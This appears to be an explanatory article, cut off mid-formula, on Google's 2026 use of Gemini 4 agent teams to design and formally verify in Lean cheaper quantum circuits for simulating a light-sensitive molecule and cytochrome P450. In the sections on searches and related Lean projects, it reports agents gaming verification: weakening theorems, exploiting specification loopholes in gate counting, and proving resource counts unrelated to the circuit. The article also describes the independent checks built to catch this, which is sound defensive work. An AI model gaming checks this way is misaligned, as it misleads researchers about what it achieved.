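# Gemini 4 and cheaper quantum algorithms for simulating molecules and enzymes

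## What did Google announce, and what does it cost to simulate a molecule on a quantum computer?

Quantum simulation of chemistry means using a quantum computer to work out how a molecule's electrons and nuclei behave. The idea is decades old, but the known programs need far larger and more reliable machines than anyone has built. In November 2026, researchers at Google DeepMind and Google Quantum AI published programs that do two such simulations with fewer computing resources. One follows the motion of a light-sensitive molecule, C₂₃H₂₀N₃O, and by the researchers' measure it needs 8.22 times fewer resources than the best earlier version. The other finds energy levels in the reactive core of cytochrome P450, the family of enzymes that breaks down most human medicines, and it needs 2.49 times fewer.

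Programs of this kind are called circuits. A circuit is a fixed list of elementary operations (gates) on the machine's units of memory (qubits). Shirobokov, Jaderberg and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering formally verified quantum programs with AI*, describe how teams of AI agents running on Google's Gemini 4 model designed the circuits and proved them correct in the proof checker Lean. The paper also covers three other problems: how fast fusion fuel slows down a passing alpha particle, how to compute the arcsine function, and how to search an unsorted list with many queries at once.

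Nobody has run either chemistry circuit, because no existing machine could hold one. The reductions, including the "eight times cheaper" figure, come from counting what a future machine would have to do. Google stressed that only the estimated resource requirements have fallen, according to the Chinese news report *谷歌Gemini 4智能体优化量子算法* (凤凰网, 2026). Chemists have so far learned nothing new about either molecule.

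Accounts of the work differ slightly in their numbers because the paper changed. An early version, dated 10 November 2026, puts the saving for the light-sensitive molecule at 8.08, and the revised version of 17 November puts it at 8.22. The fusion figure rose from 10.9 to 11.8, while the P450 figure stayed at 2.49. DeepMind announced the work publicly on 23 November in *Finding faster quantum algorithms with agents and formal verification* (Shirobokov, Jaderberg and Babbush, 2026). Press coverage tends to round the chemistry results to 8 and 2.5, which fits either version.

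### Why molecules overwhelm ordinary computers

The electrons in a molecule share a single quantum state, which assigns a number, called an amplitude, to every possible arrangement of all the electrons. An exact simulation has to keep track of all those numbers.

The list of amplitudes grows very fast with the number of orbitals. Chemists often describe electrons by the orbitals they occupy, and each orbital has room for two electrons of opposite spin. Each of those places is either full or empty, so every additional place doubles the number of possible patterns. The P450 model has 58 orbitals, so it has 116 places and 2¹¹⁶ patterns, or about 8 × 10³⁴. The model contains exactly 63 electrons, which rules out most of these patterns but still leaves about 4 × 10³³, too many for any conceivable memory to store an amplitude for each.

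The light-sensitive molecule is even harder to simulate. Its simulation tracks 187 electrons and 47 nuclei, recording each one's position on a grid with 256 points along each of three axes. Each particle has almost 17 million possible positions, so the 234 particles together have 2⁵⁶¹⁶ possible arrangements, a number with nearly 1,700 digits.

Chemists using classical computers approximate, often very well, by keeping only the part of the list that seems to matter. A quantum computer doesn't need to store the list explicitly. Each qubit can be in a superposition of 0 and 1, so the state of n qubits has an amplitude for each of the 2ⁿ patterns of 0s and 1s. The electrons of the P450 model fit into 116 qubits, one for each place an electron can occupy. The molecule needs 5,616 qubits, eight for each of the three coordinates of 234 particles.

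Nobody can read the amplitudes out, because a measurement returns one pattern of 0s and 1s and destroys the rest. The program must therefore change the register's state so that the quantity a chemist wants shows up in the result, and those changes use nearly all of the computing resources.

A system's Hamiltonian is the operator that gives its energy and determines how it changes in time. For the light-sensitive molecule, it has a term for the kinetic energy of each particle and a term for the electrical attraction or repulsion between each pair, proportional to the product of their charges divided by the distance between them. With 234 particles, there are 27,261 pairs. The P450 Hamiltonian is simpler in one respect, since it treats the nuclei as fixed while the electrons move, which chemists call the Born–Oppenheimer approximation. This approximation fails for many reactions set off by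 light, where electrons and nuclei move on comparable timescales, so the simulation of the light-sensitive molecule treats the nuclei as quantum particles too.

A chemist can use the Hamiltonian to find energies. Applying it to certain states, called eigenstates, only multiplies each state by a number, which is that state's energy. The ground state is the eigenstate with the lowest energy. In the P450 problem, the circuit must estimate the energy of any eigenstate within 0.1 hartree (the atomic unit of energy) of the ground state. The root-mean-square error must be at most one thousandth of a hartree, or one millihartree (mHa), which is about 2.6 kilojoules per mole.

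A chemist may also want to know how a molecule's state changes over time. Applying the operator e^(−iHt) to the current state, where H is the Hamiltonian, gives the state after time t. The circuit for the light-sensitive molecule has to apply this operator with t set to one femtosecond, a millionth of a billionth of a second, and with an error of at most 0.01, whatever state the particles start in.

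Both jobs mainly involve building the Hamiltonian into a block of gates and repeating the block many times. As time passes, an eigenstate of energy E changes only in phase, which means its amplitudes rotate at a speed set by E. The quantum algorithm known as phase estimation uses that rotation to determine the energy.

### Logical qubits, T gates and lookup tables

Today's quantum computers have hundreds to thousands of qubits, according to Anthropic's *Designing more efficient quantum circuits with Claude* (2026), which describes similar work, and those qubits are highly sensitive to disturbance. Errors would overwhelm a computation of a billion operations. Error correction spreads one unit of information over many noisy physical qubits, which together form a logical qubit, and repeatedly checks them for faults. All qubit counts for the two chemistry circuits refer to logical qubits, and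 the number of physical qubits needed would be much larger.

Error correction also changes which operations take the most resources. Clifford gates, a family that includes flipping a qubit and flipping one qubit only if another is 1, take few resources in the most widely studied designs. The control software can often just record the gate and adjust later steps, or fold the gate into a measurement. But an ordinary computer can efficiently simulate any circuit made only of Clifford gates, so a useful quantum program also needs gates outside this family.

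The usual addition is the T gate, which rotates the phase of a qubit's 1 state by an eighth of a turn. An error-corrected machine of this type cannot apply it directly. It has to prepare an auxiliary qubit in a "magic state", reduce the errors in that state to a very low level, and then use it up to perform a single T gate. This preparation takes most of the computation's resources, so Shirobokov and colleagues count T gates and ignore Clifford gates. They count the Toffoli gate, which flips one qubit if two others are both 1, as four T gates. The Toffoli is the quantum version of the logical AND, and circuits for adding, comparing and multiplying numbers consist largely of Toffolis.

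*Discovering state-of-the-art quantum circuits with large language models* (Gu, Kemeny and colleagues, 2026) describes two restrictions on quantum arithmetic that ordinary programs don't face. A circuit can't branch on an intermediate value to skip instructions that don't apply, because the register may hold many values in superposition. It must contain the gates for every case, and all of them count toward the total. It also can't overwrite or discard a temporary result, because the leftover information stays entangled with the answer and corrupts it.

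Temporary results go into ancillas, workspace qubits that start in state 0 and must return to it. Returning them usually means running part of the calculation backwards, which takes more gates. But if an ancilla holds only a copy of something still present elsewhere, the machine can measure it in a suitable way and repair the side effects with Clifford gates, which uses no T gates. Algorithms designed so that their ancillas hold such copies therefore need fewer T gates.

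Both restrictions affect lookup tables, known as QROM (quantum read-only memory). A chemistry circuit repeatedly needs constants such as the strength of an interaction or the angle of a rotation. The table takes an address in one register and writes the matching entry into another. If the address register is in a superposition of 3 and 7, the two registers end up in a superposition of address 3 with entry 3 and address 7 with entry 7. The table is part of the circuit and has gates for all its entries, so a longer table generally needs more T gates. Some versions load several entries at once into spare qubits and select among them, which takes fewer gates but more qubits. In the earlier P450 circuit, the angles read from such tables occupy 247 of the 481 qubits.

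### How the cost adds up

A single formula covers both simulations:

**spacetime cost = logical qubits × walk steps × T gates per step**

Multiplying the last two factors gives the total number of T gates, so the usual shorthand is Q·T. One-time preparations add very little to that total. In the molecule's circuit, setting up a reusable resource for rotations takes 247 T gates out of roughly a hundred billion.

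If a machine produces magic states at a fixed rate, its running time is proportional to the number of T gates, and it has to keep all its logical qubits alive throughout. Multiplying qubits by gates therefore reflects both how large a machine the computation needs and how long it runs. DeepMind's announcement describes this product for general readers as "a metric that combines required qubits and operations", as quoted in らぼまる's *Google DeepMind、Gemini 4で量子アルゴリズム改善論文を発表* (2026). The product also makes it harder to flatter a result by reducing one number and ignoring the other. A designer could otherwise save gates by enlarging the lookup tables' workspace without limit, or save qubits by discarding every temporary result and computing it again whenever the circuit needed it.

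The weighting is a modelling choice. Different weights would suit a machine that could perform many T gates in parallel or store idle qubits with little overhead. But in both chemistry problems the new circuits use fewer qubits and fewer T gates than the old ones, so they need fewer resources under any sensible weighting, though the size of the saving may vary.

The walk step is the repeated block. Quantum gates must be reversible and preserve total probability. A Hamiltonian generally does neither, so a quantum computer can't apply it directly. The standard workaround is to write the Hamiltonian as a weighted sum of valid quantum operations. The circuit puts a label register into a superposition that reflects the weights, applies the operation corresponding to each label, and then undoes the superposition. This encodes the Hamiltonian divided by λ, the sum of the absolute values of the weights,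 which is called the 1-norm.

The division is where the expense arises. A large 1-norm shrinks the Hamiltonian inside each step, so each step accomplishes less and the circuit needs more of them. For motion over a time t,

number of steps ≈ λ × t,

plus a small correction that depends on the accuracy. The earlier circuit for the light-sensitive molecule has a 1-norm of about 216,000 hartree, and a femtosecond is 41.34 atomic units of time. The two multiply to 8.93 million, and the circuit has 8,930,416 steps, so the correction hardly matters here.

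Energy estimation follows a different rule:

number of steps ≈ π × λ / (2ε),

where ε is the permitted error. Two states whose energies differ by ε rotate at speeds that differ by roughly ε/λ per step. The circuit has to run for something like λ/ε steps before the gap between them is wide enough to measure. Halving the permitted error doubles the length of the run.

The P450 circuits improve on this with a method called spectral amplification. It rewrites the Hamiltonian so that its energies, measured from a guaranteed lower limit, follow a cosine curve of the angle that phase estimation measures. The energies of interest lie near the bottom of the curve, where it is almost flat, and there a small change in energy corresponds to a comparatively large change in angle. Energies near the bottom are thus easier to tell apart than the 1-norm would suggest. An effective norm replaces λ in the formula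 for the number of steps:

λ_eff = √(E_gap × (2Λ − E_gap)).

Here Λ is the norm of the rewritten Hamiltonian, and E_gap is the distance from the guaranteed lower limit to the top of the energy range that the circuit must cover. In the new P450 circuit, Λ is about 97.4 hartree and E_gap is 4.835 hartree, so λ_eff is 30.3 hartree, less than a third of Λ. At an error of 1 mHa, the circuit would need about 47,600 steps. The actual number is 47,487 because the error analysis is slightly tighter.

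As an invented example, suppose a circuit with 100 logical qubits uses 2,000 T gates per step to simulate a small molecule with a 1-norm of 50 hartree for 20 atomic units of time. The simulation needs about 50 × 20 = 1,000 steps and therefore 2 million T gates, so its spacetime cost is 100 × 2 million = 200 million.

If a designer rewrites the Hamiltonian in a way that halves its 1-norm, the number of steps drops to 500, and the number of qubits multiplied by the number of T gates drops to 100 million. A better lookup table then cuts each step from 2,000 to 1,500 T gates, which brings that product to 75 million. Reusing workspace cuts the qubits from 100 to 80, which brings it to 60 million. No single change reduces the product by more than half, but together they reduce it 3.3-fold because the factors multiply.

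In the same toy circuit, reducing the number of gates can require more qubits. If a larger table cut the T gates per step to 1,600 but needed 20 more qubits, the cost would fall from 200 million to 192 million, a gain of only 4 per cent. If the table needed 40 more qubits, the cost would rise to 224 million. If a chemist wanted an energy to within 1 mHa instead of a short stretch of motion, the rule for energies would require about 78,500 steps, compared with 1,000 for the motion.

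### The two simulations before and after

For the real circuits, the "before" figures describe the best earlier circuit, which Shirobokov and colleagues adjusted to include improvements other researchers had published since. This lowered the baseline and so reduced the measured improvement from their own agents. The published resource estimate for the molecule was 6.77 × 10¹⁵, and the adjusted one is 4.98 × 10¹⁵. For P450, the adjustment lowered the estimate from 2.26 × 10¹² to 1.09 × 10¹². The estimates cover one femtosecond of motion for the molecule and one run of phase estimation for P450. Like earlier estimates for the two problems, they exclude preparing the initial state.

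| Simulation | Logical qubits | T gates | Spacetime cost | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C₂₃H₂₀N₃O, before | 6,198 | 8.04 × 10¹¹ | 4.98 × 10¹⁵ | |
| C₂₃H₂₀N₃O, after | about 6,000 | about 1.0 × 10¹¹ | 6.06 × 10¹⁴ | 8.22 times |
| Cytochrome P450, before | 481 | 2.26 × 10⁹ | 1.09 × 10¹² | |
| Cytochrome P450, after | 333 | 1.31 × 10⁹ | 4.37 × 10¹¹ | 2.49 times |

The rounded entries for the molecule follow from its spacetime cost, given that the circuit needs at least 5,616 qubits to hold the particles and uses fewer than the baseline's 6,198. The circuit behind the 8.08 figure has a slightly higher spacetime cost, with exactly 6,057 qubits and 1.02 × 10¹¹ T gates. Its improvement came mainly from a 2.7-fold drop in walk steps, from 8.93 million to 3.33 million, and a 2.9-fold drop in T gates per step, from about 90,000 to about 30,600. The qubit count barely changed because the circuit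 still has to store the particles' coordinates, which take up over nine tenths of the register.

P450 shows almost the opposite pattern. Its walk steps fell by only 3 per cent. The saving came from a 1.67-fold reduction in T gates per step and a 1.44-fold reduction in qubits, so on a machine with qubits to spare it would shrink to about 1.7-fold. Even after the eightfold reduction, simulating a femtosecond of the light-sensitive molecule takes about 1,400 times the computing resources of one P450 energy estimate.

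## How did the agents find the circuits, and what do the Lean proofs guarantee?

Nobody can test the two chemistry circuits by running them, because they are too large for any existing quantum computer. A classical computer simulating the 333 logical qubits of the new P450 circuit might have to track 2³³³ amplitudes, roughly 10¹⁰⁰. Researchers could test smaller versions, but a design that works on ten qubits can still fail at full size, for instance if a register overflows or small errors accumulate over tens of thousands of walk steps.

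A large enough quantum computer would only partly solve the problem. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *QEDIA* that measuring the registers halfway through would disturb the computation, and that an unknown quantum state cannot be copied for later inspection. Gu and colleagues explain that software that optimises circuits automatically usually avoids the difficulty by making only changes already known to preserve a circuit's behaviour. The resulting circuits therefore stay close to the original design.

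A mathematical proof covers every input without running the circuit, so Shirobokov and colleagues accepted a circuit only if it came with one. In their arcsine problem, an ordinary computer can quickly test circuits built from reversible versions of classical logic gates. The agents reached a spacetime cost of 415,200 with these gates. They then used Lean to work with gates that the fast tester can't handle, which lowered the figure by 11 per cent, to 369,800. The chemistry circuits had no fast test of the whole design.

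### How a search runs

Each search starts with a specification, a file in which researchers state in Lean's formal language what the circuit must do and how to count the resources it uses. The researchers write "sorry", Lean's placeholder for a missing definition or proof, where the circuit, the size of its workspace and the proofs belong. They then freeze the file so that all teams work on the same problem.

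The P450 specification shows why the wording needs care. If it required only an accurate ground-state energy, a circuit with no gates could pass, because its designer could write the answer into the formula that converts the final measurement into an energy. The specification therefore requires one circuit and one formula to work for every energy in a range 0.1 hartree wide. A circuit that ignores its input gives the same estimates for every state in the range, so it could pass only if the range were at most 0.002 hartree wide, a fiftieth of the actual width.

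Teams of Gemini 4 agents filled in the gaps. Each researcher set up one team and chose its models, prompts and division of labour. The simplest team was a single agent reworking one candidate circuit. Larger teams had specialist agents for designing parts of the circuit, analysing errors and writing Lean proofs. While looking for ideas, the agents could reason in ordinary language, run numerical optimisations and use remote computing clusters.

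An agent may find it easier to report a lower cost by weakening the theorem, changing a definition it depends on, or adding a convenient assumption than by improving the circuit. A separate program outside the agents' reach therefore rechecks every submission against the frozen file. A submission passes only if the theorems and all the definitions behind them match the originals, the proofs contain no placeholders and rely only on Lean's three standard axioms, and the proved cost equals the claimed one.

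This check rejects broken proofs and false claims about the resources a circuit uses. It can't detect a flaw in the specification itself, because a submission that exploits the flaw still meets every formal condition. Some submissions did this, for example by taking advantage of how the specification counted gates instead of improving the circuit. Researchers revised the specifications when they found these loopholes.

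Teams share their verified circuits through a wiki with one directory per problem. A new circuit normally replaces the current record only if it reduces the quantum resources required by at least 5 per cent, so that other teams don't have to adapt to trivial updates. Once a problem has an established solution, a smaller reduction is enough if the new version also shortens the Lean code by at least 20 per cent, because long files slow down Lean's checking and may exceed the amount of text an agent can work with at once. The wiki also holds partial proofs that other teams can import, and notes on successful, promising and failed ideas. One note contained a proof that a proposed shortcut couldn't work, which stopped two proposals from other teams.

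Every four hours the teams meet on a shared forum for what the researchers call a conference. Agents ask questions, criticise claims and propose constructions for other teams to try. The rules encourage direct replies because agents on an unstructured message board tend to post status reports and ignore everyone else's. A claim posted at a conference counts as established only after a team has proved it and published the result in the wiki.

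### Where the ideas came from

For the two chemistry simulations and the fusion problem, Shirobokov and colleagues traced each verified improvement to the source of its new idea. Averaged over the three problems, 61 per cent of the improvement came from ideas within a team, 15 per cent from other teams' wiki entries or Lean files, and 24 per cent from conferences. They calculated these shares on a logarithmic scale, so two successive halvings of the resources required count equally, even though the first removes twice as much. They counted only improvements made after both the wiki and the conferences were in use.

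The share of the reduction that came from other teams' ideas ranged from 13 per cent in the fusion problem to 63 per cent in P450. Given the average, it must have been about 40 per cent for the light-sensitive molecule.

Seven teams worked on that molecule. After Team 1's initial run, the lead changed teams eight times, and the final circuit combines techniques from three teams. Team 1 proposed the idea behind the largest single reduction in the resources the circuit needs, 34 per cent, at a conference without a proof, and Team 2 refined and proved it. In the fusion problem, teams built on each other's versions of one idea across five successive wiki records, reducing a shared workspace register from 288 qubits to 231. Later records reduced it to 210.

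These percentages involve some judgement, because a single proof often draws on a team's own search, the wiki and a conference. They also don't measure how much the exchange helped, because a team working alone might have found some of the same ideas later, or might have got stuck.

The human researchers chose the problems, set up the teams, and put their expertise into writing and revising the specifications. They didn't give the agents ideas or steer the research during a run, although the system allows both. According to 凤凰网, Google says the researchers also supervised the agents' progress. The agents built on published work by people. For example, the central device in the P450 circuit follows a suggestion from an earlier paper.

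### Hoare triples and gate counts

Lean has no built-in knowledge of quantum computers. The researchers extended its general mathematics library, Mathlib, and existing Lean code for quantum information with definitions of quantum programs and their costs. Their main tool for reasoning about programs is the Hoare triple, which computer scientists have long used for ordinary software:

**{precondition} program {postcondition}**

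For an ordinary program, the version used here means that if the precondition holds at the start, the program will finish and the postcondition will then hold. For example, if x is 3 and the program adds 1 to it, x ends up as 4.

A quantum state can partly satisfy a condition. If a measurement would find a qubit in state 0 with probability 0.3, the qubit satisfies the condition "the qubit is 0" to degree 0.3. A quantum triple is valid if, for every starting state, the final state satisfies the postcondition to at least the same degree as the starting state satisfied the precondition.

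Consider the gate that flips a qubit:

**{the qubit is 0} flip {the qubit is 1}**

A qubit that starts in state 0 satisfies the precondition to degree 1 and, after the flip, the postcondition to degree 1. A qubit with a 0.3 chance of being 0 has a 0.3 chance of being 1 after the flip. The two degrees are equal for every starting state, so the triple is valid. If the program did nothing, a qubit starting in state 0 would satisfy the precondition to degree 1 but the postcondition to degree 0, and the triple would be invalid.

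Proofs of this kind start from the postcondition and work backwards. If the last gate is U and the postcondition is Ψ, the weakest condition that must hold just before the gate is

U†ΨU,

where U† is the operation that undoes U. The Hadamard gate, for example, turns 0 into an equal superposition of 0 and 1, and applying it again restores the 0. If the postcondition is "the qubit is 0", the condition before the gate is "the qubit is in that equal superposition". A qubit that starts in 0 satisfies this condition to degree one half, and a measurement after the gate does find 0 half the time. For a longer program, the proof repeats this step for each gate until it reaches the beginning.

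A gate can reverse the sign of a qubit's 1 amplitude without changing the chances of measuring 0 or 1, and later gates can turn the changed sign into a wrong answer. The library's definition of an exact subroutine therefore covers every possible postcondition. For each one, the circuit must return its ancillas to 0 and satisfy the condition at least as often as the ideal operation would. The probabilities of a condition and its opposite add up to 1, so a circuit that satisfied one too often would satisfy the other too rarely. The circuit must therefore satisfy every condition exactly as often as the ideal operation would.

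The chemistry circuits only have to be approximately right. In the specification for the light-sensitive molecule, the error limit of 0.01 takes the form

‖W(|ψ⟩|0…0⟩) − e^(iφ)(e^(−iHt)|ψ⟩)|0…0⟩‖ ≤ 0.01

for every starting state ψ of the particles. W is the operation that the circuit performs, the zeros are the ancillas, and φ is an overall phase that no measurement can detect. The double bars stand for the distance between the state that the circuit produces and the ideal one. A circuit that moved the particles correctly but left its workspace disturbed could fail this test.

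The library adds up the gates in the circuit. Some circuits measure a qubit partway through, and the result determines which gates come next. The library then counts the option with more T gates, so the T-gate totals are worst-case figures.

### What the proofs cover

The proofs for both chemistry circuits apply at the level of individual Clifford and T gates. They establish the resources each circuit needs and show that its total error stays within the limit, including the error from approximating arbitrary rotations with a fixed set of gates. In the P450 circuit, this approximation shifts the energies by at most 4 × 10⁻⁷ hartree, and the proof adds this to the phase estimation error.

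The molecule's circuit needs more than 3.3 million rotations, and nobody has calculated them at this scale. The proof shows that suitable rotations exist and that sequences of gates can approximate them, and it establishes how many T gates those sequences take. It doesn't provide a complete list of gates to load into a machine. A known method could calculate the rotations in a time that grows polynomially with their number. The earlier circuit for the same molecule also lacks calculated rotations and a complete gate list.

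Lean can't check whether a specification describes the right problem. If the researchers had entered the wrong charge for a nucleus, a proof about the resulting circuit could still be valid. Mistakes can also arise when translating ordinary mathematics into Lean. *Benchmarking Agents for Proving Theorems in Quantum Algorithms and Quantum Information* (2026) notes that two formulas that look identical on paper can become different statements in Lean if the underlying definitions differ. *Lean-QuantumAlg* (Zhang, Jing and colleagues, 2026) mentions an ambiguous problem posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős that needed a second proof once people had settled what the question meant. People therefore still have to check the physical model and the rules for counting computational resources, though they don't have to read the proofs.

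A specification can also be stricter than the science requires. A grid point, like an orbital, can hold at most two electrons, and the fusion specification covered only states that obey this rule. The agents therefore used a circuit that handles three or more electrons on one point incorrectly, and proved in Lean that this situation never arises. This shortcut was largely responsible for a 12.8-fold drop in the number of walk steps. By contrast, the specification for the light-sensitive molecule requires correct behaviour even for states that real electrons can't occupy, because the researchers wanted to match the earlier circuit. The agents couldn't use the same shortcut there.

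### Other Lean projects for quantum programs

Ren and colleagues published QEDIA in October 2026. Like Google's library, QEDIA brings quantum Hoare logic into Lean. AI agents wrote the QEDIA library and its program proofs under human supervision. They verified eleven programs, including phase estimation and building blocks for simulating electrons on a lattice. One program repeats an operation up to N times until a measurement signals success. The agents proved that it succeeds with probability at least 1 − 4^(−N), which is over 99.9 per cent for five attempts. Zhang and colleagues note that QEDIA's published version doesn't set limits on the resources its programs use.

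Lean-QuantumAlg, also from October, directly addresses the resources an algorithm uses. Zhang and colleagues warn that an AI agent can prove a circuit correct and then prove a resource count unrelated to that circuit. In their example, three controlled-NOT gates (which flip one qubit if another is 1) swap two qubits. An agent could "prove" the gate count by showing that 3 = 1 + 1 + 1, without referring to the circuit. Their framework derives both correctness and the resource count from a single run of the algorithm, and the count includes repeated attempts and classical processing.

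The group used AI agents to verify nine known algorithms in this way, including a quantum attack on the RSA-2048 encryption standard. It also measured how much a person still has to read. The RSA development and the library code it imports come to about 193,000 lines. A reviewer who already trusts the framework needs to read about 830 of them (0.43 per cent), and a reviewer who doesn't trust it needs to read about 4,400. Line counts are a poor guide to reading time, since a few lines of definitions can be harder to judge than pages of routine code.

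*Formally verified harness for Shor's order finding algorithm with O(n^(2+ε)) gate cost* (Suresh, Courtney and colleagues, November 2026) describes a more restrictive system, which is used for Shor's algorithm, the quantum method for factoring large numbers. People or AI agents submit only a plan for breaking a large multiplication into smaller ones. If they prove that the plan meets a short list of conditions, existing proofs guarantee that the whole factoring circuit is correct. Contributors have much less to prove this way, but they can't improve anything outside the multiplication. Google's agents could redesign the entire walk step, but they had to prove that the new design worked.

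## How did simulating a light-sensitive molecule become eight times cheaper?

The molecule C₂₃H₂₀N₃O resembles compounds that chemists have proposed for a new generation of solar devices. When such a compound absorbs light, an electron and two protons move within it. Coupling the electron's movement to the protons' might let a device capture light more efficiently. *Efficient Simulation of Pre-Born-Oppenheimer Dynamics on a Quantum Computer* (Pocrnic, Loaiza and colleagues, 2026) used the molecule as the largest of five test cases for a new algorithm. Google's agents had to beat the circuit from that paper.

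### Why light breaks the usual approximation

The Born–Oppenheimer approximation works because nuclei are much heavier than electrons. Even the lightest nucleus, a single proton, has about 1,836 times the mass of an electron, so the electrons normally adapt almost at once when the nuclei move. A chemist can therefore fix the nuclei in one arrangement, calculate the energy of the electrons, and repeat this for other arrangements. The results form a potential energy surface, and the nuclei move over it roughly as a ball rolls over hills.

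Each excited state of the electrons has its own surface. In many reactions the lowest surface lies far below the rest, and chemists can ignore the others. Light lifts the molecule onto a higher surface. On the way back down, the nuclei often pass through arrangements where two surfaces come close together or touch, and there a small movement of the nuclei can switch the electrons from one state to the other. The molecule ends up in a superposition in which the nuclei move differently on each surface, so no single surface can describe their motion.

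The protons also cause a problem because they are light enough to tunnel, which means they can pass through an energy barrier that they couldn't climb over. *Fault-Tolerant Quantum Simulations of Chemistry in First Quantization* (2021), by Su, Berry and colleagues, lists the tunnelling of hydrogen atoms among the cases where the approximation fails. The reaction of C₂₃H₂₀N₃O involves both excited electrons and moving protons.

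Other quantum algorithms can solve some problems of this kind with less computation, but they use a simplified model of a molecule's vibrations and electronic states, which researchers have to fit to surfaces calculated beforehand. Pocrnic and colleagues note that the number of calculations rises steeply when the nuclei move a long way, as they usually do in photochemistry. Researchers also need to know in advance which arrangements of the nuclei matter. Pocrnic and colleagues avoid these requirements by simulating electrons and nuclei together, starting only from their charges and masses. *End-to-End Simulation of Chemical Dynamics on a Quantum Computer* (2026) takes the same approach on a different kind of grid and names photochemistry as a likely early application.

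### What the circuit has to do

In symbols, the molecule's Hamiltonian is

**H = Σ pᵢ²/(2mᵢ) + Σ qᵢqⱼ/rᵢⱼ**

Here p is a particle's momentum, m its mass and q its charge, and r is the distance between two particles. The first sum runs over the 187 electrons and 47 nuclei, and the second over all pairs of these particles.

The particles move in a cubic box 44 ångströms wide (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre). With 256 grid points along each axis, neighbouring points are 0.17 ångströms apart, or 0.326 bohr (the atomic unit of length, about 0.529 ångströms).

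Pocrnic and colleagues based the grid spacing on the shortest wavelengths the particles are likely to have. A particle's wavelength shrinks as its momentum grows, and the grid needs at least two points per wavelength. The electrons closest to the most highly charged nucleus move fastest. For oxygen, with a charge of 8, the rule gives a maximum spacing of π/8, or 0.39 bohr.

Two particles can also occupy the same grid point, where the formula 1/r would give infinity. The Hamiltonian therefore treats any distance below one grid spacing as one spacing. For two nuclei, the minimum is √8 spacings, or about 0.49 ångströms. Nuclei repel each other and never come that close in an ordinary reaction. The shortest chemical bond, in the hydrogen molecule, is about 0.74 ångströms long.

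The circuit has to advance this system by one femtosecond, a small fraction of the time the reaction takes. The resource count excludes preparing the starting state and reading out the result. The error limit of 0.01 covers any disturbance left in the workspace qubits, which Pocrnic and colleagues didn't include in their limit. Shirobokov and colleagues calculate that, by this stricter test, the earlier circuit's error is guaranteed only to stay below about 0.041.

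That difference favours the earlier circuit, but probably only slightly, because greater accuracy requires relatively few extra gates in this kind of simulation. Pocrnic and colleagues found that reducing the permitted error a billionfold would raise the number of Toffoli gates for this molecule from 2.73 × 10¹¹ to only 4.13 × 10¹¹.

### The circuit to beat

Pocrnic and colleagues, most of whom work at the Canadian quantum computing company Xanadu, found a way to use one block of gates for all 27,261 pairs of particles instead of a separate block for each. The circuit puts two label registers into a superposition over every pair, weighted by the product of the two particles' charges. It swaps the coordinates of the pair's first particle into one fixed set of qubits and those of the second into another. It then applies the interaction there, swaps the coordinates back and undoes the labels.

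Fetching each of the two particles means choosing among 234 registers, so the number of gates grows in proportion to the number of particles, even though the number of pairs grows with the square of that number. For a smaller reaction, between ammonia and boron trifluoride, the method reduced the number of Toffoli gates more than tenfold compared with the best previous estimate.

For C₂₃H₂₀N₃O, Pocrnic and colleagues estimated 2.73 × 10¹¹ Toffolis and 6,198 logical qubits, which gives the published spacetime cost of 6.77 × 10¹⁵.

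Six months later, two of the same researchers, Pocrnic and Motlagh (2026), lowered that figure without changing any gates inside the walk step. They proved in *Improved constant factors for qubitized Hamiltonian simulation* that such simulations can stop sooner than earlier proofs allowed.

Repeating a walk step d times lets a circuit build a polynomial of degree d, and the designer chooses one that closely matches e^(−iHt). Finding the number of steps therefore means finding the lowest degree that is accurate enough. The standard polynomial comes from the series

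**e^(iτ cos θ) = Σ iᵏ Jₖ(τ) e^(ikθ)**

where τ is the 1-norm multiplied by the time, k runs over all positive and negative whole numbers, and the Jₖ are Bessel functions, a family of oscillating curves familiar from the physics of waves. Once k passes τ, Jₖ(τ) becomes tiny very quickly. The series can therefore stop soon after k = τ.

Numerical calculations had already suggested this, but the best proof required about 1.36τ steps (the exact factor is e/2). Pocrnic and Motlagh used two old inequalities for Bessel functions to bound everything after the cut-off more tightly, which reduced the requirement to τ plus a small correction. For this molecule, the number of steps falls from 12,136,779 to 8,930,416.

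Shirobokov and colleagues applied the result to C₂₃H₂₀N₃O, which Pocrnic and Motlagh had not done. This lowered the baseline to 4.98 × 10¹⁵. Without that adjustment, Shirobokov and colleagues could have reported an 11-fold reduction instead of an 8.22-fold one.

### Three cheaper parts in every walk step

Almost all the T gates in the earlier walk step go into three jobs, and the new circuit does each of them differently.

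| Part of a walk step | T gates before | T gates after |
|---|---|---|
| Bringing the chosen pair's coordinates together | 46,800 | 25,102 |
| Preparing the weights | 22,500 | 1,256 |
| Evaluating 1/r | 19,800 | 3,060 |
| Everything else | about 900 | 774 |
| Total | about 90,000 | 30,192 |

**Copying instead of swapping.** Swapping takes many gates because the circuit must do it twice, once to fetch the coordinates and once to return them. A swap that depends on another qubit takes one Toffoli gate for each pair of qubits it exchanges, and the circuit needs such swaps for every particle the labels might select.

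The new circuit leaves the particles' coordinates in place and copies the chosen ones into ancillas. In a superposition of positions, each position gets its own copy. This doesn't violate the rule against cloning an unknown quantum state, because the original and the copy become entangled. A copy is enough because the electrical interaction depends on where the particles are and doesn't move them during that part of the step.

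Because the original coordinates are still in place, the machine can clear the copies by measurement and repair the side effects with Clifford gates. Clearing the copies takes 908 T gates, compared with 24,194 for making them, which reduces the number of T gates in this part by nearly half.

This idea from Teams 1 and 2 produced the largest single drop in the search. Su, Berry and colleagues had published its main component five years earlier. They used copying and measurement for the kinetic energy of electrons in a representation that stores momenta instead of positions.

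**Sampling 1/r instead of multiplying**

Coordinates on a grid are whole numbers, so a circuit can calculate r² with relatively few gates by subtracting, squaring and adding. Computing 1/r from r² normally requires a square root and a division, which both need many gates.

Pocrnic and colleagues avoided both by calculating 1/r as an average of plus and minus signs. Their circuit creates an equal superposition of the numbers m from 0 to M − 1, where M is about a billion. Branches with m less than M/r keep a plus sign, while the rest alternate between plus and minus and cancel in pairs. With r = 4, a quarter of the branches remain, so the average is 1/4. To decide which branches remain, the circuit tests whether m²r² is less than M². This test requires multiplying a 60-bit number by an 18-bit one in every walk step, which takes more gates than any other part of the calculation of 1/r.

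The new circuit has no such multiplication. It divides the range of r² into intervals and approximates 1/r on each one by a cubic polynomial. Within an interval, a rescaled variable x runs from 0 to 1, and the polynomial has the form

**w₀(1−x)³ + 3w₁x(1−x)² + 3w₂x²(1−x) + w₃x³**

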